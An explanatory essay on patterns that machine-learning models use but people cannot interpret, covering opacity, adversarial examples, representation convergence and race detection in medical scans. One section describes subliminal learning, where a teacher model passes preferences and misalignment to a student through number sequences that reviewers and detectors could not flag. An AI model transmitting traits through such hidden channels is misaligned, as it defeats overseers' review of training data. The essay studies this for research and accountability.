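# Knowledge that machine learning finds and humans cannot interpret, and what it means for rights and social norms

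## What it means for a model to find a pattern that people cannot interpret

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. Engineers gather records of past cases, and a computer searches them for patterns that help predict new cases. The result is a model, a formula that takes facts about a case and produces a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a patient has a tumour. Banks, hospitals, insurers, employers and courts use such predictions in decisions about people.

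Many of the regularities that models find are familiar, such as the tendency of people who have missed payments before to miss them again. Others are uninterpretable patterns, which let a model predict well even though people cannot state them or cannot say why they hold. The rights and customs that govern decisions about people developed when humans made those decisions and could usually be asked for a reason. When a model uses an uninterpretable pattern, its prediction may be correct without anyone being able to give a reason for it, and it is not obvious how far those rights still apply.

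### How a model comes by its rules

Suppose a lender has records of 100,000 old loans. Each record holds a hundred facts about the borrower, such as income and years at the current address, and also shows whether the borrower repaid. In the simplest kind of model the prediction is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

The x's are the facts, and the w's, or weights, set how much each fact counts. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are bad. The training procedure measures the total error E between the predictions and what happened, and works out for each weight whether a small increase or decrease would reduce E. It then moves every weight a short step in the better direction (wᵢ becomes wᵢ − η·∂E/∂wᵢ, where η sets the length of the step) and repeats the process. After many rounds the error stops falling. The engineers then test the model on loans kept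 out of training, because a model can fit its training examples very well and still fail on new ones.

A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, consists of layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. A network with 100 inputs, two inner layers of 200 nodes each and a single output has 100×200 + 200×200 + 200 = 60,200 connection weights, which is tiny by current standards. Hooker and Hooker (2017) observe in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* that only the inputs and output of such a network mean anything to a reader, while the numbers in between stand for no concept that anyone uses. They think this is also why networks do so well, since training can settle on combinations for which no word exists.

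People still make many choices, such as what outcome to predict, which examples to use and which facts to record. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) points out that a lender who wants to avoid defaults and a lender who wants profit will train different models. But nobody writes the rule that ties a given fact to a given score. That rule consists of the model's weights, which are found by search during training.

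### Secret, technical, inscrutable, nonintuitive

People call algorithms "opaque" or "black boxes" for largely unrelated reasons. In a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished deliberate secrecy, the audience's lack of technical training, and the difficulty of understanding models because of their scale and how they work. Selbst and Barocas adapt her scheme and add a fourth reason, that a rule may be fully readable and still make no sense.

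A model is secret when the people it affects do not know that it exists or cannot find out how it works. For example, a letting agency might buy a "tenant score" from a data firm. The formula just adds up the answers to three questions, so it is simple enough for any applicant to check by hand, but the firm keeps it as a trade secret and worries that applicants would game it. This kind of secrecy is much older than machine learning, and it ends when the firm discloses the formula.

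Disclosing a rule helps people less when they need expertise to understand it. If a city publishes the code it uses to assign school places, a parent who cannot read code gains nothing from this, though a programmer could explain the rule to her in an afternoon.

A model is inscrutable when its rules are too many or too entangled for a person to follow, even with full access. Let the lender hand its network, with all 60,200 weights and every document about it, to a team of statisticians. They can run it on any applicant and read off her score. What they cannot do is say in advance how the score would change if she moved house, because the effect of the address depends on the other ninety-nine facts. The test that Selbst and Barocas use, which they take from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person can run the model in the mind. Four mathematical properties make this easier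 or harder:

- In a linear model, each extra unit of an input changes the output by the same amount.
- In a monotonic model, more of an input always pushes the output the same way.
- In a continuous model, the output never jumps at a threshold.
- The dimensionality of a model is the number of inputs, and people cannot picture more than three.

A credit-scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980, long before modern machine learning, broke all of these. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had stayed between six months and a year and five months got 30, and those between a year and a half and three years and five months got 27. The score did not return to 39 until seven and a half years. A patient person could memorise that one rule, but nobody could keep in mind thousands of such rules, each depending on the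 rest.

A rule is nonintuitive when people can read it but cannot make sense of its link to the outcome. Suppose the lender replaces the network with a single rule that adds ten points if the applicant's last grocery order included radishes, and the rule keeps working for years on loans the lender had not used to find it. The rule is easy to apply, but nobody knows why it works. Selbst and Barocas distinguish "nonintuitive" results from "unintuitive" ones, which surprise people but are easy to accept once explained, and from "counterintuitive" ones, which are the opposite of what people expected. People have no expectations about a nonintuitive result to begin with.

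The two difficulties need different solutions. If a model is inscrutable, people need a usable description of its rules. If a rule is nonintuitive, people can already describe it but don't know why it is what it is. Simplifying the model therefore doesn't help with nonintuitive rules, as in the radish example. Basing models on causes instead of "mere correlation", as many people demand, doesn't solve this either. What a person does may depend on mood, sleep, food and many other things, and a causal relation established by careful experiments can be just as baffling as a correlation.

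### Where intuition runs out

People often want to see inside a model so that they can judge whether its rules are sound and fair. Selbst and Barocas agree that seeing the rules helps, but they point out that a description of a rule doesn't show whether the rule is sound or fair. People judge that by intuition, usually without noticing that they do.

Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a model that predicted how patients with pneumonia would fare, and found that it predicted a lower risk of death for those who also had asthma. A doctor could see that this was misleading. Patients with asthma watch their breathing, go to hospital sooner, and get faster and closer care there, so fewer of them die. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it could have sent home people who needed that care.

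Selbst and Barocas then suppose that the model had linked the outcome to skin cancer instead of asthma. Doctors know how asthma affects pneumonia, but they know of nothing that would explain a link with skin cancer or count against it. They would be wrong to dismiss the link as an accident of the data, but they would have no evident reason to trust it. Selbst and Barocas's central argument is that people can use intuition to recognize plainly good or plainly bad rules, but not to judge patterns that are true but strange. People turn to machine learning to find such patterns.

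Patients with asthma really did die less often, so the pattern in the asthma case was true. The danger was in how a hospital might have used it, and doctors noticed this only because they already knew how hospitals treat asthma. A link to skin cancer could pose the same danger without anything to alert them.

People can also be too quick to accept an intuitive explanation for a pattern. In another well-known case, researchers found that a model for telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background of the photographs. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow until they looked it up, and either answer would have made an equally convincing story. Another finding was that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive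 at the company involved suggested that such people make active, informed choices. That may be right, but the legal scholar Pauline Kim thought that some unobserved trait might explain the link, or that it might be a coincidence.

In practice, engineers tend to remove rules that look absurd and keep the strange ones by default. Some lawyers would allow only rules that make evident sense, unless the model's user can defend the others. Either default decides what happens to the strange rules without anyone having judged them. Selbst and Barocas would rather look outside the model, at how its makers built it and what they wrote down as they worked.

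### Whether such a pattern counts as knowledge

In *Alien knowledge* (2017), the technology writer David Weinberger argued that people used to equate knowing the world with finding the simple order behind it, but now rely on models that machines have made for themselves. These models are often too complex for anyone to follow, yet in some fields they are more accurate. "Knowing the world may require giving up on understanding it," he wrote. The Berkman Klein Center's *Learn from machine learning* (2021) quotes him later going further and calling the models' inexplicability "not a drawback but a truth". On this view, the world is too full of particulars for human principles to capture, and the models describe it more closely than those principles did.

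Philosophers since Plato have held that a true belief is knowledge only if the believer also has a justification for it, since a lucky guess about a horse race can be true. On a demanding reading, somebody must be able to give that justification. If nobody can, the lender with the radish rule has a good tool for prediction but knows nothing about radishes and debt. One can answer that a long record of correct predictions is itself a justification. Weinberger goes further and concludes that the traditional idea of knowledge has to change.

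Hooker and Hooker ask what science would lose if it settled for "naked prediction", numbers that come with no account of the things they describe. They imagine a Newton who never finds the law of gravity but has a machine-learning system and the astronomical records. When he prints out what the system has found about planets and moons, he gets hundreds of pages of interlocking numbers that the system can use but he cannot. An intelligible law would have let him apply the same force to any other solar system and start on its physics at once, but a defender of naked prediction can reply that the right data from that other system would serve as well. Hooker and Hooker find that most of the practical arguments for understanding can be answered in a similar way. One possible exception concerns physical systems that change their whole behaviour in response to indefinitely small differences. A computer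 must round its numbers, so it may miss the change. Otherwise, they argue that understanding is valuable for its own sake.

Someone who has been refused a loan has more at stake than understanding the decision. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) argues that people who ask "why?" about a decision want reasons that would justify it, not just a causal account. He therefore prefers to define a process as opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. Under the philosopher Paul Humphreys's older definition, a process is opaque to anyone who does not know everything about it that is relevant to what we can learn from it. By either definition, a process can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Current language models are an odd case because, according to Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*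 (2026), neither the user nor the copy of Claude Opus 4.8 they are talking to has insight into the model's machinery. The essay also predicts that organisations that build such models into their procedures will lose steps that people could once survey.

### What nobody can know about a set of data

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is "shallow" when the people affected do not know how a system works but its operator could tell them. It is "standard" when the experts do not know either, as with an inscrutable model. "Deep" opacity concerns the data rather than the model. It arises because nobody can know what a dataset might reveal when it is combined with another or analyzed with a method that does not exist yet.

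Hospitals used to throw away most of the readings from monitors attached to premature babies. When researchers fed the continuous readings into an analysis system, they found signs of life-threatening conditions that appeared before any symptoms. No one who agreed to the monitoring could have known that the readings contained these signs. The discovery saved lives, but similar analysis of what people buy or search for may reveal their politics or sexuality. Müller concludes that informed consent, on which European data protection relies heavily, requires people to agree to something that neither they nor the experts can foresee.

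Müller sees one way to avoid deep opacity, which is to limit the information before anyone collects it. Suppose a researcher asks people a sensitive yes-or-no question, and each person tosses a coin before answering. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they answer yes or no at random. If a share p of them has the trait, the expected share of yes answers is p/2 + 1/4. The researcher can therefore estimate p by doubling the observed share and subtracting one half, but cannot tell from a single answer whether that person has the trait. This protection does not depend on what methods come later. Deep opacity therefore results from how organisations now gather data, although Müller expects that avoiding it would take massive changes in their practice.

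### Whether inscrutability is an excuse

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) rejects the idea that machines can be beyond understanding. He argues that people build a system for a purpose, and somebody decides that it is fit for that purpose. That person has grounds for the decision, and others can demand to see them. Kroll considers it a category error to call the system inscrutable, because this shifts attention from the people who chose the tool to its mechanics.

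Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without tracing its internal calculations. One is to study its design, including what the makers wanted, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The other is to study its behaviour by measuring its inputs, its outputs and what happens to people afterwards. Aircraft are very complicated, yet their makers give firm guarantees about them. An advertising company may be unable to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but it knows whether its system makes money. If a firm has trained a model on whatever data was available, with no clear idea of what the result should capture, Kroll considers the obstacle to understanding a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", and calls it malpractice when harm follows.

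This argument is decisive against secrecy and seriously weakens inscrutability as a defence. A lender that never measured whom its network turns away cannot plead ignorance of how the network behaves. The argument is weaker against nonintuitive rules. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that relies on the quality of a borrower's clothes. Good clothes go with income, and so with repayment, but wearing them does not make anyone creditworthy, so he thinks a careful reviewer should reject the model. Most people would agree, because they know how easily someone can borrow a suit. They have no such background knowledge about the radishes. Even if the lender documents its purpose, tests the rule and publishes the results, as Kroll asks, no one will be able to say whether radishes are a fair ground for refusing a loan. A reviewer who insists on a known mechanism will reject the rule and lose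 some accurate predictions.

### The values at stake

The law forbids treating people unequally because of certain traits, called protected characteristics. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers lending in the United States, lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among others. A proxy is a permitted piece of data that carries information about a protected characteristic, such as a postcode in a city where ethnic groups live in different areas.

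Even when a model is not given a protected characteristic, the characteristic can often be inferred reliably from enough other data. A lender can even truthfully give a proxy for it as the reason for a refusal. Proxies are harder to notice when the patterns are uninterpretable. People might suspect that a postcode is a proxy, but few would suspect radish purchases or a combination of forty harmless-looking facts inside a network. The lender could check whether radish buyers come mostly from one group only if it knew which group its applicants belonged to, and Selbst and Barocas note that American credit rules in some cases bar lenders from collecting that information.

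Five established values bear on decisions that rest on such patterns.

- Equal treatment: a protected characteristic should not cost anyone a loan, a job or their liberty, whether a decider uses it openly or through a proxy.
- Reasons for decisions: a person who meets with a refusal should learn the specific grounds, and American lenders may not simply reply that the applicant's score was too low.
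- An effective remedy: people should be able to challenge a wrong decision and get it changed, which United Nations University's *Rational opacity governing intelligence beyond understanding* considers largely illusory against a system that handles millions of cases a day.
- Privacy: people should have a say in what others find out about them, including what others infer from data that they gave for a different purpose.
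- Relevant grounds: a decision should turn on facts that have something to do with the question, which is Kroll's complaint about the clothes.

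## Image classifiers that learn from patterns people cannot see

The clearest experimental evidence that models use uninterpretable patterns comes from image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "truck". In the early 2010s researchers found they could make an accurate classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that nobody could see the difference. In a well-known case, a network recognised a panda correctly but called the altered picture a gibbon. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples.

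### How to change a picture without anyone noticing

An attacker makes an adversarial example by adjusting the picture while keeping the model's weights fixed, the reverse of training. The attacker works out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would push the model towards a wrong class t, changes all the pixels slightly in those directions, and repeats, keeping the result within a small distance ε of the original. In symbols, the attacker looks for the picture x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε that makes L(x′, t) smallest, where x is the original picture and L is the model's error if t counts as the right answer.

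In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of size ε = 0.5, spread evenly over the picture, would move each number by 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, which is less than one per cent of the range from dark to bright.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that classifiers fooled by adversarial examples are responding to something that does help to tell the classes apart. Many researchers had regarded these examples as faults in the models that better training might remove. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1.

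- A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] is greater than zero.
- A useful feature is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the rules allow, so that E[min y·f(x+δ)] is still greater than zero.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it predicts well on ordinary pictures but an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change.

Ordinary training favors features only for how well they predict a label. For the label "dog", a tail or a pair of ears has no advantage over an equally predictive texture that people cannot see.

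### A training set with the wrong labels

To find out whether non-robust features are enough for a classifier to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else could help:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled pictures.
2. They chose a target class for each training picture and altered the picture imperceptibly until the classifier assigned it to that class.
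3. They labelled the altered picture with the target class, so that a person would see a dog with the label "frog".
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. Under the random scheme, any class could be the target, so about one picture in ten kept its true label by luck, but overall the labels were unrelated to what a person would see. Under the fixed scheme, each class took the label of the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every label was wrong. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The restricted version had nine broad classes, such as birds and insects.

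| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10 or 11% of the time. The fixed scheme is the harder test, because a person who studied those pictures would learn to call dogs frogs and get almost every ordinary picture wrong. The new CIFAR-10 classifier gave the correct answer for 43.7% of ordinary pictures and the shifted answer for only 16.2%. It did equally well on test pictures that other researchers collected later.

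Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the fixed scheme using a robust classifier, one trained to resist small changes, to guide the alterations. This time the new classifier was right on 5.8% of ordinary pictures and gave the shifted answer on 65.5%, so it had learned what a person would have learned. The surprising result therefore depends on the invisible patterns that ordinary classifiers use, and relabelling alone doesn't produce it.

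Robust training also gives an idea of how much these patterns add to accuracy. The robust classifier reached 90.8% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, against 95.3% for the standard one. For some other kinds of data, however, such as criminal records, a short readable rule can be as accurate as a complex model.

### Objections to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the work in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations had added faint patterns that people could see if the patterns were stronger. He trained a very simple model that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 6.8% with the fixed labels. So such patterns account for some of the random-label result, perhaps more than this simple model could detect, but he found no sign that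 they contributed to the fixed-label result.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered pictures so that they fooled one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. A new classifier trained on these pictures, with wrong labels assigned by a fixed rule, got 2.8% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 33.2% when he altered the pictures in the usual way. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit faults in a single model. The original team accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They had claimed only that useful invisible patterns exist and cause part of the problem, so repairing faults will not eliminate it.

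Another objection is that the information comes from the model that labelled the pictures. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) used a half-trained classifier to label the CIFAR-10 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new classifier trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled pictures was right 49.7% of the time. Wallace concluded that a model's wrong answers leak information about the model. He saw both experiments as cases of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. He also used a model trained on handwritten digits to label photographs of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new model trained on those photographs and labels read digits with 91% accuracy.

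Engstrom and colleagues replied that the features themselves leak from one classifier to the other. For example, a classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs may call a horse on grass a frog. A second classifier trained on that mistake will learn the same association, which will help it recognize real frogs. This explanation seems right for the fixed-label experiment. People could not see what passed from the first classifier to the second, but it worked on ordinary photographs, even when the second network had a different design.

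The experiment therefore shows that ordinary photographs contain patterns that people can't see, and that a model can use these patterns alone to classify new photographs far better than chance. It doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier relies on them when it can also use visible patterns. The photographs were of animals and vehicles, not people, though models have since recognised patients' race in X-rays in which doctors see no sign of it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This matters for anyone who is owed reasons, because an explanation that mentions only the ears and the tail leaves out part of what produced the answer.

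### Artefacts or knowledge

The philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out that these patterns, which critics had called noise and defenders had called real features of the data, could also be artefacts. An artefact is a repeatable pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as lens flare in a photograph. Artefacts mislead people who don't know where they come from, but they can carry real information. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch, and a naive listener might think the horn itself had changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

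The patterns might also be knowledge that people lack the senses to acquire. Many birds have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, so they see real contrasts in each other's feathers that people miss. Buckner suggested borrowing a test from sociology, where researchers often have no fully reliable method and trust a result more if several independent methods agree on it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. The classifiers in the 2019 experiments had learned from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues added three methods that learn without labels: matching two versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They used a different training set from the 2019 work. Its pictures keep their correct labels but contain mainly non-robust features. They then compared each method's accuracy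 with its accuracy on ordinary pictures. For CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods kept 31% of its normal accuracy on the non-robust pictures and 79% on robust ones. With labelled training alone, the two kinds of picture had seemed about equally useful.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a particular training method. They had extracted the features with a model trained on labels, which might have favoured that method, but features extracted with the other three methods also transferred poorly. This counts against the idea that classifiers have found something about dogs and frogs that people have missed. The patterns can still be useful, since the 2019 classifiers got ordinary pictures right. But if a decision about a person relied on such a pattern, the outcome could depend on which training method the engineers happened to choose.

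### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Language models can pass on preferences much as Wallace's digit reader passed on its skill through pictures of clothes. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They removed any output that did not fit a strict format, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student chose owls much more often than it had before this training.

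The same thing happened with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. It also happened with misalignment, a tendency to behave in harmful ways that the makers do not want, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as detectors could reliably find the trait in the data.

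Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. In a simplified version, the student starts with weights w and the teacher has weights w + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, let g be the list of numbers that describes how the output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction (g·d)g. The dot product of that direction with d is (g·d)², which is never negative. So whatever the input is about, the step never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer.

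The argument applies only when both models start from the same weights. In the experiments, numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano had the effect on a student based on the same model but not on one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. The effect did occur in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had developed both from the same partly trained model.

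Later work has made it less clear when the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a way of retraining a model by adding a small set of new weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found it without LoRA, when they retrained all the weights of a small model. They also found weak transfer between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

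Tang and colleagues also identified part of the signal. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the effect remained in one family of small models and 5 to 36% in another. This part of the pattern is nonintuitive rather than inscrutable, because anyone can count how often each number occurs, but nobody would guess that the counts convey a preference for a certain animal. The traits tested so far are simple, as Nature Asia notes in its summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026. Even so, a reviewer who reads all of a model's training data and finds nothing objectionable can't be sure that the model learned nothing objectionable from it.

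### Whether models come to share our concepts

Some researchers expect models to become less alien as they improve. Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that models trained on different data for different purposes increasingly represent the world in the same way, because they are all modelling the same reality. A model's representation of an input is the list of numbers that the input produces in one of the model's inner layers. To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the reasoning to people. If brains also represent that shared reality, the factors that make models more alike should make them more like brains. Uninterpretable patterns might then become rarer as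 models improve.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", including the evidence from human brains, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards. Other recent studies are more cautious. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) notes that earlier work established convergence for groups of images or texts, not for individual ones. Two models can agree well on average and still treat a particular picture or person's file quite differently.

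Some of the measured similarity between models may have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a similarity score for which 1 is a perfect match. Trained models scored 0.612, but untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' common design. The similarity that remained after training was mostly in how the models took in a question, and did not extend to how they reasoned about it. Some similarity may also be due to chance, since large networks can resemble each other by accident in many ways. For this reason, Gröger and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They calibrated the scores against randomly paired inputs, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026)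 takes their work to suggest that some of the reported convergence is spurious.

Even real agreement between models would not show that they rely on the features people see. Adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others trained separately, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to similar non-robust features that the classifiers have learned. Tests of convergence mostly use ordinary inputs. In ordinary photographs, the visible and invisible signs of a dog occur together, so a model that relied on either would place the dogs near each other. The 2019 experiment could tell the two kinds of sign apart only because it used pictures in which they indicated different animals.

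## Medical scans from which a model can tell a patient's race

Patterns that humans cannot see matter more when they reveal a protected characteristic, and researchers have studied this most closely in medical scans. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary neural networks to predict patients' race from X-rays and other scans. The networks did this very accurately, but the team could not find out how.

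### How accurately the networks predicted race

The team used nine collections of scans and the patients' self-reported race. They defined race as a social category rather than a genetic one, because discrimination depends on how people see themselves and each other. The three largest collections were chest X-rays from Boston (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford (CheXpert) and Emory University in Atlanta. Together they held about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. The other six were chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

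The study measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model that always ranks the pair correctly gets 1.

On chest X-rays of new patients from the same collection, the networks had AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients. The team also tested each network on the other two collections, in case it had learned the quirks of one hospital, and the AUCs there were between 0.91 and 0.98. For CT scans, the AUC was 0.96 on the original collection and 0.87 and 0.90 on two others. For mammograms, it was 0.81.

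Gichoya and colleagues contrast their results with the widely held belief among radiologists that identifying race from a scan is almost impossible, but they give no scores for doctors on the same images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared a chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists and found that the model picked up significantly more about race than the radiologists did.

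### The search for the cue

If the networks relied on a known difference between the groups, such as average body size, that difference alone should predict race about as well as the scans do. The team tested whether any of the likely differences did.

| Possible cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
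| Disease | Use the image model only on X-rays with no disease | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the X-ray, where bone shows | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Several together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.65 |

None of these differences comes close to explaining the result. Even among patients of similar body-mass index, the image models scored between 0.92 and 0.99. Disease leaves the most room for doubt, because a network's AUC fell to 0.75 when the team trained it on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases. Some of that fall may be due to a smaller training set, since balancing a collection usually means discarding images.

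The team also damaged the images to see which parts the networks needed.

- Cropping: they divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole picture. This rules out one telltale spot, such as a marker in the corner.
- Filtering out fine detail: networks trained on images with only the broad shapes left did well until the images were badly degraded, so they do not depend on fine texture.
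- Filtering out broad shapes: networks trained on what remained did well even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Recognizable anatomy is therefore not necessary either.
- Lowering the resolution: the AUC stayed above 0.95 down to 160 × 160 pixels, and even images of 4 × 4 pixels gave better results than chance.
- Blurring and adding noise: these did more damage, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred images and 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy ones, but did not remove the signal.

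The pattern a model uses to tell a patient's race from a scan holds across hospitals and kinds of scan. It counts as uninterpretable because the people who looked for it could not say what it is.

### Brightness and the way the X-ray is taken

Later work explains part of the effect. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted how many pixels had each shade of grey in each of 298,827 X-rays and discarded all information about where those pixels were. A model that used only these counts predicted race with an AUC of 0.77. This helps to explain why cropping made so little difference, but 0.77 is far below the AUC of models that use the full images.

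The way hospitals take the images is another part of the explanation. The X-ray beam can pass through the chest from back to front or from front to back, which is usual when a patient is too ill to stand. If patients of one race get one of these views more often, a model can use the view to help predict race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that William Lotter's 2024 study found that the view contributes a good deal to race prediction. Lotter's result makes it harder to accept Gichoya and colleagues' assumption that two of their hospitals took X-rays in the same way whatever the patient's race.

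The effect is also weaker in some kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models that analyzed ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately, even at other hospitals, but they predicted race less accurately, and their race predictions did not hold up there. The researchers think the models predicted race indirectly, through other traits that differ on average between racial groups.

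### Deleting the race field

Withholding race from a model does not guarantee equal treatment, because other data can reveal it. Models that diagnose disease from X-rays were never given a race field, yet the images contain the information. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. In the language of discrimination law, such data can act as a proxy for race, although nobody chose it for that purpose and nobody can identify which part of it reveals race.

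Developers can try to remove the signal from the images, but Gichoya and colleagues doubt that this can work, because the signal seems to be throughout them. Sutariya and Petersen had modest success by cropping X-rays to a box around the lungs. They trained a model to detect disease in the Boston images and then measured how well its internal numbers predicted race. On Stanford images, cropping reduced the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and hardly changed the AUC for disease (0.742 to 0.738). On Boston images, cropping did not reduce the AUC for race at all. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that artificially varying the training images also makes race harder to detect.

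Human supervision, another common safeguard, can fail to reveal that a model's errors fall mainly on patients of one race. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the Gichoya study, that if a model misclassified all Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images would not be able to tell. A radiologist who reads a scan carefully may well catch a tumour that the model missed, but if most of the patients with missed tumours are Black, she cannot see that from the scans.

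Anyone who has the patients' recorded race can check whether a model makes more errors for some racial groups than for others. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend that collections of medical images include self-reported race where possible. If a hospital deletes race from its records, the model can still infer it from the scans, but an auditor can no longer compare error rates by race. American lenders have a similar problem when credit rules bar them from collecting the data they would need to detect a proxy for a protected trait such as race.

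### Whether some groups get worse diagnoses

Gichoya and colleagues based their concern about unequal diagnosis on earlier studies and did not measure it themselves. One of those studies, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, found that chest X-ray models misclassified sick patients as healthy more often if the patients were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. This error is serious because the patient may go without treatment.

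Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked whether such gaps are related to what the models encode. A model encodes a characteristic if people can recover it from the numbers inside the model. The test has three steps:

1. Train a network to detect a disease, without telling it anyone's race.
2. Freeze its weights and remove the last layer, which turns the internal numbers into a diagnosis.
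3. Train a new last layer to predict race from the same internal numbers.

In *Reading Race*, a disease model tested this way gave an AUC of 0.86 for race. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays and found that models that encoded a characteristic more strongly also tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Among models detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between how strongly they encoded race and the size of the racial gap was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation.

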